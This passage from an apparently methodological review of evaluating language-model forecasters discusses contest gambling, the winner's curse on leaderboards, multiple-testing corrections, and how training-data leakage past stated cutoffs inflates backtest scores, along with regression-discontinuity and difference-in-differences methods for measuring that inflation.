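Shared causes also affect who wins a contest. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss. Each of N other coins has a 2/3 chance of heads if the hidden coin lands heads and a 1/3 chance if it lands tails. Three forecasters state the probability of heads for each of the N coins without knowing how the hidden coin landed. The calibrated forecaster says 1/2, which is correct given what anyone can know. One gambler always says 2/3 and another always says 1/3. The table shows their expected logarithmic scores per coin (higher is better).

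| Forecast | If the hidden coin is heads | If the hidden coin is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

A proper scoring rule guarantees that the calibrated forecaster has the best average score. But however the hidden coin lands, one of the gamblers has a better expected score. With 100 coins, the calibrated forecaster wins only if between 42 and 58 land heads, which happens about 4% of the time. Each gambler wins about 48% of the time.

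An ordinary significance test would not reveal the gamble, because it treats the coins as independent. With 400 coins, such a test would put the lucky gambler's lead over the calibrated forecaster at about 3.5 standard errors on average. But r is 1/9 in this example, so however many coins there are, they provide no more information than nine independent ones.

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximize the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer, and who preferred forecasts that few competitors shared. It is unclear whether language models adopt such strategies, and Paleka and colleagues note that the models' forecasts are not very consistent with each other. But even without deliberate gambling, if many models have different biases about an election, those at the top of the leaderboard will tend to be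 the ones whose bias happened to match the result.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that when only the top few places earn a prize, gambling with distorted answers can improve a forecaster's chance of winning one, even if the questions are independent. They simulated contests with five questions about numerical quantities, in which one forecaster knew the exact probability distributions and 30 others did not. When this forecaster answered honestly, they finished in the top three 13.46% of the time. Distorting the answer to one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

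They also simulated contests with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 forecasters. The group that reached the top five most often was skilled forecasters who randomly changed their answer to the question closest to 50% to either 0% or 100%. Skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached the top five least often, behind even an unskilled group whose errors were up to four times as large.

Longer contests reduce this incentive if the questions are independent. In the simulations with numerical questions, distorting one answer was much less useful once a contest had about ten questions. In the coin example, however, adding coins makes an honest forecaster even less likely to win, because all the coins depend on the same toss.

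### The winner's curse

The winner of a large contest will usually look too good even if nobody gambles. If 100 equally skilled forecasters enter and their scores contain independent errors, the best score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors better than the winner's true skill. The average is about 1.5 standard errors with 10 entrants and 3.2 with 1,000. If the standard error is 0.01 on the Brier score, the winner of the 100-entrant contest will appear about 0.025 better than it is, which is about the size of the gap between superforecasters and the best language model of 2024. This effect is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value.

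Entrants in a forecasting contest have correlated errors because they answer the same questions and often use the same underlying models. If the errors of any two entrants have correlation ρ, the overestimate from picking the winner is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Correlated questions have the opposite effect because they make every score noisier. With a design effect of 2.9, an overestimate of 2.5 true standard errors appears as 4.3 standard errors on a leaderboard that ignores clustering.

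Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the winner's curse on several AI leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly ranked the models on a random subset of a benchmark's tasks and compared the top model's score on the subset with its score on all the tasks. They then scaled the average excess to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, the top score of 79.2%, shared by two models, was about 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The method could not clearly separate the top 13 of the 173 models.

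A published entry may already be the best of several versions tested privately. Yang and Chen cite evidence that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on a public comparison site before one release and published the best. Related versions make similar mistakes, so 27 of them offer fewer chances for luck than 27 independent models would. Yang and Chen calculate that a fair test needs the threshold for 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the versions are. This is about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors in a one-sided test, instead of the usual 1.64.

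A researcher who tries 27 prompts in a forecasting backtest and reports the best one creates the same problem. Readers cannot correct for it exactly unless they know how many prompts the researcher tried. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many unreported attempts there could have been with a published lead still statistically significant. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of freely available models, 391 of 394 leads over the next model down were not significant even if each developer had made only one attempt.

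### How to test a winner fairly

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new questions, since good luck in the first test does not carry over to an independent one. Xu and colleagues did this by splitting each benchmark in half, choosing the leader on one half and scoring it on the other. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's original score was wrong by an average of 2.38 percentage points. Their statistical correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. The correction does not require setting aside half the questions, but its theory assumes that tasks are independent.

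In its tournament for the fourth quarter of 2024, Metaculus used separate questions to select bots and to compare them with the Pros. According to *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, it ranked bots on 280 questions that the Pros had not answered and kept 122 others for the comparison. This removes most of the winner's curse. But both sets of questions came from the same quarter, so a lucky bet on an event that influenced both could still inflate the selected bots' results. Testing those bots in the following quarter would be a stronger check.

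Preregistration limits the number of hidden attempts. The evaluator publishes the forecasting system, the questions, the scoring rule, the clusters and the main test before the outcomes are known. Zhang and Stadie similarly fixed their procedure for choosing a comparison model in a backtest before they looked at the relevant results. They later noticed an imbalance in how far ahead some forecasts were made, and added an analysis to address it. They logged the change, kept the planned analysis as the main one and reported both, so readers can see how much the change mattered.

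The significance threshold needs to be stricter when there are many entrants. *The Copier Line* tests 527 ForecastBench entries against market prices. If all of them were exactly as accurate as the market, about 26 would still appear to beat it at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. With 100 entrants, a two-sided test requires a gap of 3.48 standard errors.

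Controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the entrants that pass, is less strict. In the usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value's limit is its rank times the permitted rate, divided by the number of tests. The evaluator finds the last p-value that is no greater than its limit, and that entrant and all those before it pass. With 100 entrants and a permitted rate of 10%, five entrants pass if the fifth-smallest p-value is at most 0.005 and no later one meets its own limit.

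The Bonferroni correction is better for a claim about one particular winner, while false discovery control suits a search for promising systems. Neither corrects p-values that ignore clustering. With a design effect of 2.9, an apparent gap of 3.48 standard errors is really about 2.0, which is far too small to pass the Bonferroni test with 100 entrants.

A ranking rule can also reduce the role of luck by rewarding entrants for answering a larger share of the questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should expect a worse score on any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly. They can protect their average by skipping such questions. Metaculus ranked the bots in its 2024 selection by the lower end of each one's confidence interval, so a bot with a high average on a few questions would rank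 below one with a slightly lower average on many. Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring forecasters to answer every question, or entering the crowd's median for any they skip.

A platform that adds up points across questions can reward coverage too much, letting a forecaster climb the rankings by copying the crowd's median on every question. One forecaster, then in Metaculus's top 50, thought a new user could reach the site's top 100 this way within a few months.

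## Why stated training cutoffs do not guarantee a clean test

Adding questions to a backtest does not help if the model's training data contains the answers. Backtests rely on the developer's published training cutoff to prevent this, but the training data may include information about events after that date.

### How an outcome gets into the weights

Suppose researchers running a backtest ask a model to forecast, as of January 2023, whether a country will enter a recession by the end of that year, but the model's training data run to mid-2024. As Zhang and Stadie explain, the answer can leak even if the training data don't contain the question. If a recession occurred, the training data can also include reports of layoffs, central bank statements and poor company results attributed to weak demand. Common contamination checks look for a benchmark's own text in the training data, so they largely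 miss this kind of leakage.

Later text can help a model predict an outcome without stating it. For example, text about the COVID-19 pandemic gives a model good evidence against the Tokyo Olympics taking place in 2020, even if none of its training text mentions the Games.

Information can also leak when a question resolves after the cutoff. If the forecast date is in January, the cutoff in March and the resolution in June, the training data cannot include the outcome, but it does include two months of news that a forecaster in January lacked. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, therefore drops a question for any model whose cutoff is later than the question's estimated start. Without this filter, models with recent cutoffs, such as GPT-5.4 (August 2025), can look better at forecasting than they are.

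### What the published date means

Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable. Developers don't choose these dates to separate training data from test data. The date when a model's knowledge starts to become sparser may be more useful to users than the date of the last training document.

For some of its Claude models, Anthropic gives both the date through which the model's knowledge is most reliable and the date its training data end. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* lists these as January and July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and February and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives only the February date for Haiku, under "Knowledge cutoff". An evaluator who relied on that table and collected questions from March to July 2025 would be testing Haiku on events from its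 training period.

OpenAI's documentation is less detailed. *GPT-6 Astra* gives a single "knowledge cutoff" of April 30, 2026, which leaves open whether any training data are from after that date.

A cutoff may also cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers then fine-tune the model, partly on people's ratings of its answers, and Paleka and colleagues warn that data collected later can leak a little information about the future. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* gives the February 2025 date for public information from the internet, but no date for non-public data from third parties or data from labeling services. For the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic says the training data may include users' feedback and bug reports, as well as text generated by other models. A user's complaint that the model named the wrong president could reveal events after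 the cutoff, as could text from a model with a later cutoff.

Recent facts can also reach a model through its system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts before the user's message. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported copy of the prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai website, which stated that Donald Trump was inaugurated on January 20, 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using the developer's API with their own prompt.

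Some developers publish no cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, looked for the stated cutoffs of 35 models and found none for 12, including models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon.

### Measuring a cutoff from outside

Pęzik and colleagues also estimated the cutoffs. They asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death, and used an algorithm to find the dates when the quality of its answers dropped.

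For xAI's Grok 4, the drops in answer quality came in November 2024 and January 2025, close to the stated cutoff of November 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its answers became much worse after September 2023. A stated cutoff that is too late does no harm to a backtest, except that it excludes some clean questions. A stated cutoff that is too early is dangerous because the model may have been trained on the answers, as with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its stated cutoff was September 2021, but its answers dropped in quality both then and in April 2022, which suggests that its training data included some information about the seven months in between.

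Asking a model for its cutoff is less reliable. Grok 4 gave a date about a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, almost three years before the date OpenAI states.

Pęzik and colleagues' method finds where a model's average performance falls, so it can miss scattered knowledge of later events. It also cannot detect what a model knows if the model refuses to answer. For example, it found that the performance of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o dropped at the end of October 2023, which matches the model's stated cutoff, but the model refused to answer 99% of the questions about later events.

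Paleka and colleagues tried to get past such refusals in the same version of GPT-4o. When they asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. They then added a system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, and the model correctly answered that the two had met on November 15 in San Francisco. The meeting was not announced until November 8, after the model's stated cutoff.

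In a footnote, Paleka and colleagues say they cannot confirm that this was leakage. Press reports in October had discussed a possible November visit, so the model could have guessed the most likely date. One correct date is weak evidence of leakage, and a convincing test would need many events that nobody could have predicted in October.

### Release dates, buffers and frozen weights

The safest cutoff is the model's release date, since its weights cannot contain later information unless the developer changes them. Evaluators can easily check for changes if anyone can download the weights, but otherwise they have to trust the developer.

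Anthropic tells users in its help pages that it is "constantly updating Claude's data", but the new data arrive in new models. Anthropic says it does not update the weights of an existing model ID. Some older short names, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", point to the most recent dated version, so an evaluator should record the full ID. Even with fixed weights, information can leak through web search if the model has access to it.

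Starting the test at the release date discards every question between the cutoff and the release. Starting at the stated cutoff plus a buffer keeps more of them. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months, while Zhang and Stadie used 30 days. For Haiku 4.5, a 30-day buffer after the February date would still leave about four months of training data inside the test period. A buffer also needs a reasonably precise starting point, and for Qwen3.5, one of the models Zhang and Stadie tested, they had only the year of the cutoff.

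*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) leaves a much wider margin after the cutoff. Its forecasting questions close no earlier than September 1, 2026, 19 to 35 months after the stated cutoffs of the models it tests. A gap that long makes it very unlikely that the models learned the answers in training, but it also means that the results are for models with old knowledge.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

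Evaluators could use decades of resolved questions if a model could act as though its cutoff were earlier. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether an instruction can make models do this. When questions asked directly about a later fact, such as who the president is, models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. When the later event only influenced the answer, as in most forecasting questions, they switched about 19.2% of the time. For example, a model told to act as though its cutoff were 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came later.

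In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 Metaculus questions, some resolved before all the models' training cutoffs and some after. They tested the models with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Without the instruction, the models scored much better on the older questions. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap. It closed 91% on business questions but 33% on politics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

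The older questions were not much easier for people. Early forecasts by Metaculus users had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one. But those users could read current news in both periods, whereas the models' knowledge was out of date for the newer questions, so outdated knowledge, rather than leakage, may explain part of the gap in the models' scores.

A second comparison is more convincing. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, which was better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen. Since the models were instructed to ignore everything after 2022, DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions suggests that it used later knowledge, whether of the outcomes or of the events leading up to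 them.

Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal whether it used knowledge of later events. Sometimes this is obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the ratifications by Turkey and Hungary. But Li and colleagues found no explicit reference to later events in about 98% of the reasoning they checked, although the gap in scores remained. Models trained specifically to reason had the cleanest explanations and the largest gaps.

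*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* found instead that reasoning models were better at adopting an earlier cutoff, succeeding on roughly 50–70% of the indirect questions. The two studies measured different things, and the effect on probabilities is the one that matters for a backtest. A reasoning model may work out which of two answers would have seemed right in 2018 and still give probabilities that lean towards what happened.

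Better prompts help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their imposed cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. This raised GPT-4o's success on indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4%, so about a third still failed. When they instead added "Let's think step by step", success fell to 25.1%.

*TEMPO* (2026) trains models to respect a cutoff and reports that this reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Its examples of leakage are facts from after the cutoff that a model cites, such as closing share prices. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model can stop citing such facts and still benefit from them.

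### The narrowing window

An evaluator of a new model therefore needs questions from after its real cutoff, and the time to collect them before release has been shrinking. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus about six months after its August 2023 cutoff. Claude Fable 5 had a January 2026 cutoff and came out about four months later, on June 9, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. Claude Fable 5.1 had a June cutoff and came out two months later, on September 1, 2026. The gap does not always shrink, since Anthropic lists the same June cutoff for the later Fable 5.2.

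Zhang and Stadie's 1,646 ForecastBench questions cover 25 months, or about 66 questions a month. At that rate, an evaluator testing Fable 5.1 would have roughly the following numbers of questions.

| Questions must date from after | Available on September 1, 2026 (release day) | Available on December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The stated cutoff (end of June) | 132 | 330 |
| The stated cutoff plus 30 days | 66 | 264 |
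| The release date | 0 | 198 |

With 66 questions and forecasts that typically differ by 10 percentage points, the minimum detectable Brier difference is about 0.034, which is larger than the gap between superforecasters and the best model of 2024. Waiting until December and using the release date lowers it to 0.020, but a backtest is meant to avoid a three-month wait. Both figures are based on the optimistic assumption that questions from such a short period are independent.

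The real numbers would be lower still, because many questions that resolve in the window opened before it. If questions must open and resolve within one month, the test covers only forecasts up to a month ahead. Paleka and colleagues warn that success over short horizons may not carry over to longer ones.

Comparing several models worsens the shortage of usable questions, because the shared questions must postdate the latest of the models' cutoffs. If developers began updating their models' weights continuously, backtesting might become impossible.

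### Training a forecaster on resolved questions

Developers can also train a model on resolved questions to make it a better forecaster, which creates a new source of leakage. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains first on "Who will win the election?" and then on "Who will win the primaries?" Because the first answer reveals much of the second, the model can get the second question right by remembering the first answer, and training rewards it for doing so.

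Sorting the questions by date removes this problem, but the model then only practices forecasting a short time ahead, because by the time it reaches a question from June, it has already learned the outcomes from January to May. Paleka and colleagues would like a training method that penalizes memorizing events, but they do not have one.

Choosing a training period is also difficult. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that far more questions resolved before a model's cutoff than after it, but the model can answer many of the earlier ones from memory. Training only on the later ones may teach it patterns specific to those few months. For example, a model trained on economic questions from a boom may learn to predict growth. The paper suggests starting from an older model, which leaves more months of usable questions, or using earlier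 events that the model does not remember well.

Training on resolved questions also moves the cutoff. If a base model's data end in January and a developer then trains it on questions that resolved up to May, a clean test has to start after May. Randomly splitting the questions into training and test sets is not enough, because a training question about one state's election result can reveal the result in a neighboring state. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends always testing on a later period than the training data, with a gap between the two. This gap further shortens the few months available for testing.

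## Measuring how much leakage inflates a backtest

When clean questions are scarce, an evaluator may keep older ones and check whether leakage affected them. The usual check compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. If the model did much better on the earlier questions, the evaluator concludes that it knew some of the answers. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can raise false alarms and miss real leakage. They also propose ways to estimate how much leakage improved a score.

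### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

A backtest score combines the model's forecasting skill, which the evaluator wants to measure, with the effects of recency and leakage. Recency is the model's legitimate advantage on events close to its cutoff, because it knows more about that period. Recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff, so either can make a model look better on events before the cutoff than on events after it.

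Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so the training data should not contain the outcomes. For each model, they split the questions at the median resolution date and measured how far the model's Brier score beat the crowd's in each half. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better relative to the crowd on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the standard check would have flagged all four for leakage.

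The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, which was not significant. It also had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017. The size of the gap therefore depended mainly on the test period.

Recency may not explain all of the original gaps. The mix of questions may have changed over time. Some questions may have opened before a model's cutoff, in which case the model could have seen news published after the crowd made its forecast. Zhang and Stadie count such news as recency if the question resolved after the cutoff. A stricter definition would count it as leakage, because nobody could have read it on the forecast date. Under either definition, the check cannot distinguish a model that has memorized outcomes from one that has not.

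Collecting more questions does not solve the problem. Let g be the time from the cutoff to a question's resolution, which is negative if the question resolved before the cutoff. Let x be the question's difficulty, measured for example by the crowd's forecast. The backtest gives the model's average Brier score, m(x, g). Let m₀(x, g) be the "honest" score, which the model would have earned without leakage. The leakage is the difference,

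L(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − m(x, g).

Zhang and Stadie assume that L is zero after the cutoff and at least zero before it. The inflation, B, is the average of L over the questions that resolved before the cutoff.

After the cutoff, the honest score m₀ equals m, so we can measure it. Before the cutoff, we can measure only m. The honest score there could be m + t(1 − m) for any t from 0 to 1, because this is always a possible Brier score and every t fits the data equally well. B can therefore be anything from 0 to the average of 1 − m. More questions give a more precise estimate of m but do not narrow this range.

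Suppose a model's Brier score averages 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.18 after it. The 0.06 difference could come entirely from a legitimate recency advantage or entirely from leakage. Leakage could also have improved the earlier score by more than 0.06. The theoretical maximum is 0.88, but a more plausible limit is 0.13, which assumes that without leakage the model would have done no worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Even this lower limit is five times the gap between superforecasters and the best model of 2024.

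A backtest can contain leakage even if the model scores equally well on questions from before and after the cutoff. If the earlier questions were harder and worsened the model's score by 0.05, leakage that improved it by 0.05 would hide the difference.

In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a before-and-after comparison to argue that contamination affects evaluations. Their benchmark, TimesX, tests forecasts of numerical series, with text as added context. They split the test period for 120 series of Google search volumes at June 2024, the stated cutoff of two language models. They also tested two models that use only the numbers and were not trained on these series. An error of 1 in the table means that a model matched a simple seasonal forecast.

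| Model | Type | Error before June 2024 | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 | +16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 | +12% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Numbers only | 0.563 | 0.573 | +2% |
| Moirai-2.0 | Numbers only | 0.691 | 0.696 | +1% |

The numbers-only models' results suggest that the later period was not much harder to forecast from past values. But these models have no general knowledge of the world that could go out of date, so comparing them with the language models cannot show how much of the language models' decline came from recency and how much from leakage. The comparison also has no confidence intervals. Whatever the cause, a backtest on the earlier period would have favored the model that did worse later, because Gemini had smaller errors than TimesFM before June 2024 and larger ones afterwards.

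### How partial knowledge of an outcome improves a score

A model can gain a lot from leakage without remembering the outcome clearly. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the forecast a share w of the way from the honest forecast, p₀, to the outcome, Y, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

p = (1 − w)p₀ + wY.

Subtracting Y from both sides gives p − Y = (1 − w)(p₀ − Y), so the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w. If the honest Brier score is b₀ = (p₀ − Y)², the score with leakage is (1 − w)²b₀, and the inflation on this question is

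b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀w(2 − w).

Suppose that, without leakage, a model would give a 30% chance that a country will enter a recession, and the recession happens. Its Brier score without leakage is 0.7² = 0.49. The table shows how different amounts of leakage change this score.

| w | Forecast | Brier score | Inflation | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.490 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.397 | 0.093 | 19% |
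| 0.3 | 51% | 0.240 | 0.250 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.123 | 0.368 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.490 | 100% |

At w = 0.5, inflation reaches 75% of its maximum, because halving the error divides its square by four. A forecast of 65% would not look suspicious, but if one question in ten were like this one and the rest had no leakage, the model's average Brier score would improve by 0.037, which is more than the 2024 gap between superforecasters and the best model.

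If the honest forecast had been 90%, b₀ would be 0.01, and even perfect knowledge of the outcome could improve the score by only 0.01. Leakage therefore matters most when the outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well. The share of questions that leaked is a poor guide to the inflation, because the inflation also depends on which questions leaked.

The formula applies only to the Brier score. It also assumes that leaked information never pushes a forecast away from the outcome. That assumption can fail, for example if the training data include reports that a merger is certain but not the news that it later collapsed.

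### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator can separate leakage from recency by adding information from outside the backtest. One option, called regression discontinuity, uses the cutoff date. A model's general knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the cutoff, but its memory of outcomes should stop abruptly there. If its scores suddenly get worse at that date, the likely cause is leakage.

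The evaluator takes questions that resolved within, say, 90 days of the cutoff and estimates the average Brier score just before and just after it. The jump is

J(x) = m(x, just after) − m(x, just before).

If the score without leakage, m₀, does not jump at the cutoff, J equals the leakage just before the cutoff. The evaluator then repeats the calculation at placebo dates, when the model had no cutoff. A jump at one of these dates suggests another cause, such as a change in the mix of questions.

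The method requires the correct training cutoff, and the dates developers state are uncertain. Two other effects can make the jump too small. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff, such as who will win an election with decisive polls, are almost settled before it, so the model can still answer them well. The training data may also contain little text about events in the last few weeks before the cutoff, because developers need time to collect it.

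The jump also measures inflation only for questions near the cutoff. To estimate the inflation of a whole backtest, the evaluator has to extend the leak-free trend from after the cutoff back into the earlier period. Zhang and Stadie tried this with GPT-4o's results on programming problems. The estimated correction for one version of the model ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the trend shape and period they used, so they did not use the correction.

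### Comparing with a model that cannot know the answers

The other option, difference-in-differences, uses a control model whose training data contain none of the outcomes in the test. Suppose the audited model's Brier score rises from 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff to 0.18 on later ones, while the control's rises from 0.17 to 0.19. The control's change of 0.02 cannot be due to leakage. Subtracting it from the audited model's change of 0.06 gives an estimated inflation of 0.04. The leakage-adjusted score for the earlier questions is 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16.

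The control does not have to be as accurate as the model under audit, because constant differences between them cancel. But the comparison works only if, without leakage, both models' scores would change by the same amount between the two periods. Evaluators cannot fully test this condition, because they cannot observe what the audited model would have scored before its cutoff without leakage. They can only check whether the two models' scores move in parallel when the outcomes could not have leaked to either. The requirements also partly conflict, because the control needs an early cutoff to avoid leakage, but a model with an early cutoff may have a different recency advantage.

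A weak control makes little use of recent knowledge, so its scores change too little and the method attributes effects of recency to leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tested Qwen3.5 with GPT-5 as the control, they estimated an inflation of 0.020. When they deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimate rose to 0.055, although neither figure was significant. The numbers-only models in TimesX would be weak controls for the same reason. A control whose scores worsen too much makes the method underestimate leakage.

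Zhang and Stadie chose GPT-5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro by their preregistered rule. On questions that were clean for both candidates, GPT-5's pattern of scores was more similar to Qwen3.5's.

Zhang and Stadie also tried a method that rewords each question several times and looks for a pattern in the remaining errors. It can detect partial leakage but cannot measure the inflation, and it misses outcomes that a model has memorized perfectly. On real data, the result depended on how they corrected for the model's overconfidence, so they treated it as only suggestive.

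### Testing the methods on planted answers

Nobody outside the developer knows how much leakage a commercial model has, so Zhang and Stadie built a model in which they controlled it. They further trained two copies of an open Qwen3.5 base model with 35 billion parameters, each on about 95 million tokens (words or parts of words). Most of this was filler text, identical for both copies. The rest was made-up news articles and similar documents about ForecastBench questions that had resolved before a pretend cutoff in April 2026. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the other copy got the same documents without them.

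Zhang and Stadie took 988 questions that the base model did not already answer confidently and correctly, and randomly assigned each one 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its document in the training text. For questions with no copies, the difference in Brier score between the two models was −0.003, which is consistent with zero. One copy improved the score by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04 and 64 copies by 0.063. The gain was therefore limited to questions whose answers appeared in the training text.

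They also re-analyzed Hubble, a set of language models whose developers had inserted test questions and answers into the training data from the start. For the version with 8 billion parameters, one insertion raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 raised it by 21, and 256 by 40. Hubble's tests did not involve forecasting, so they provide no evidence about recency, but they show that ordinary pretraining can produce the same kind of effect.

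The inflation formula was only partly accurate. Zhang and Stadie estimated w from how far the forecasts moved towards the outcomes, and got 0.24 with one document and 0.42 with 64. They sorted the questions into fifths by honest Brier score. With 64 documents, the inflation rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. The formula's predictions for 16 and 64 documents were within the 95% confidence interval in seven of ten groups, but they were too high for the hardest questions.

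Sorting by honest Brier score depends on the outcomes, so Zhang and Stadie also sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. For the most uncertain third, the formula predicted an inflation of 0.125 with 16 documents, but they found none. With 64 documents, the inflation was 0.053, less than half the prediction. The formula explains why a small leak can matter, but applying one value of w to every question could badly overcorrect a score.

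The regression discontinuity detected the planted leakage at the right date. Scores jumped by 0.052 at the pretend cutoff for the copy trained with the answers, against 0.012 for the copy trained without them. However, the true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question. The jump was larger partly because 83% of the planted answers were No, which taught the model to favor No. It lowered its forecasts by about 10 percentage points even on questions without planted answers. This hurt its scores little before the pretend cutoff, when fewer than 20% of questions resolved Yes, but more afterwards, when about 36% did. The jump therefore reflected worse later scores as well as better earlier ones, and an evaluator who treated all of it as inflation would overcorrect.

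### What the tests found in current models

Zhang and Stadie looked for a jump at the stated cutoffs of four leading models, comparing each with two controls, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. They also compared five models with GPT-5 as a control, splitting the questions at July 2025. A positive estimate suggests leakage. The last column shows the minimum detectable difference, based on clustered standard errors.

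| Test | Model | Estimate | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Jump at the cutoff | Kimi K2.6 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| Jump at the cutoff | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| Jump at the cutoff | GPT-5.5 | +0.034 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 as control | Qwen3.5 | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5 as control | Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| GPT-5 as control | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
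| GPT-5 as control | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| GPT-5 as control | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the nine estimates is significantly positive. Those for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly negative, which suggests that GPT-5 was not a good match for these models.

These results don't rule out a lot of leakage. In the experiment with planted answers, the jump was 0.052, and only three of the nine tests had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. None could reliably detect an inflation of 0.026, the size of the 2024 gap between superforecasters and the best model. Qwen3.5's cutoff falls somewhere in 2026, so the model may have learned outcomes from both sides of the July 2025 split. If leakage improved both sets of scores equally, the test would not detect it.

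The jump test did find leakage in programming, where earlier research had documented contamination. LiveCodeBench dates each problem by the contest it came from. Relative to control models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems dated before the model's cutoff than of those dated after it. Neither had a significant jump at other dates. Zhang and Stadie then tested four models with later cutoffs and found no clear leakage. GPT-5's estimate was −0.119, significantly below zero, because the control models improved more than GPT-5 did on the later problems, which violates the method's assumption.

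In forecasting, the only positive result was for GPT-5.5, and it came from a cleaner comparison. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted before its questions resolved, so the outcomes could not have influenced them. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers to old questions with the forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, submitted at the time. GPT-5.5 did better relative to those models on questions from before its December 2025 cutoff than on later ones, by 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

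This estimate uses 339 questions from the 90 days after the cutoff but only 60 from the 90 days before. Those 60 come from four sources and three months, so they form at most 12 clusters, which is few enough to make the bootstrap interval too narrow. The archived forecasts also varied in how long before resolution they were made. When Zhang and Stadie kept only those made 10 to 75 days ahead, in an unplanned analysis, the jump was 0.108, but only 31 questions from before the cutoff remained.

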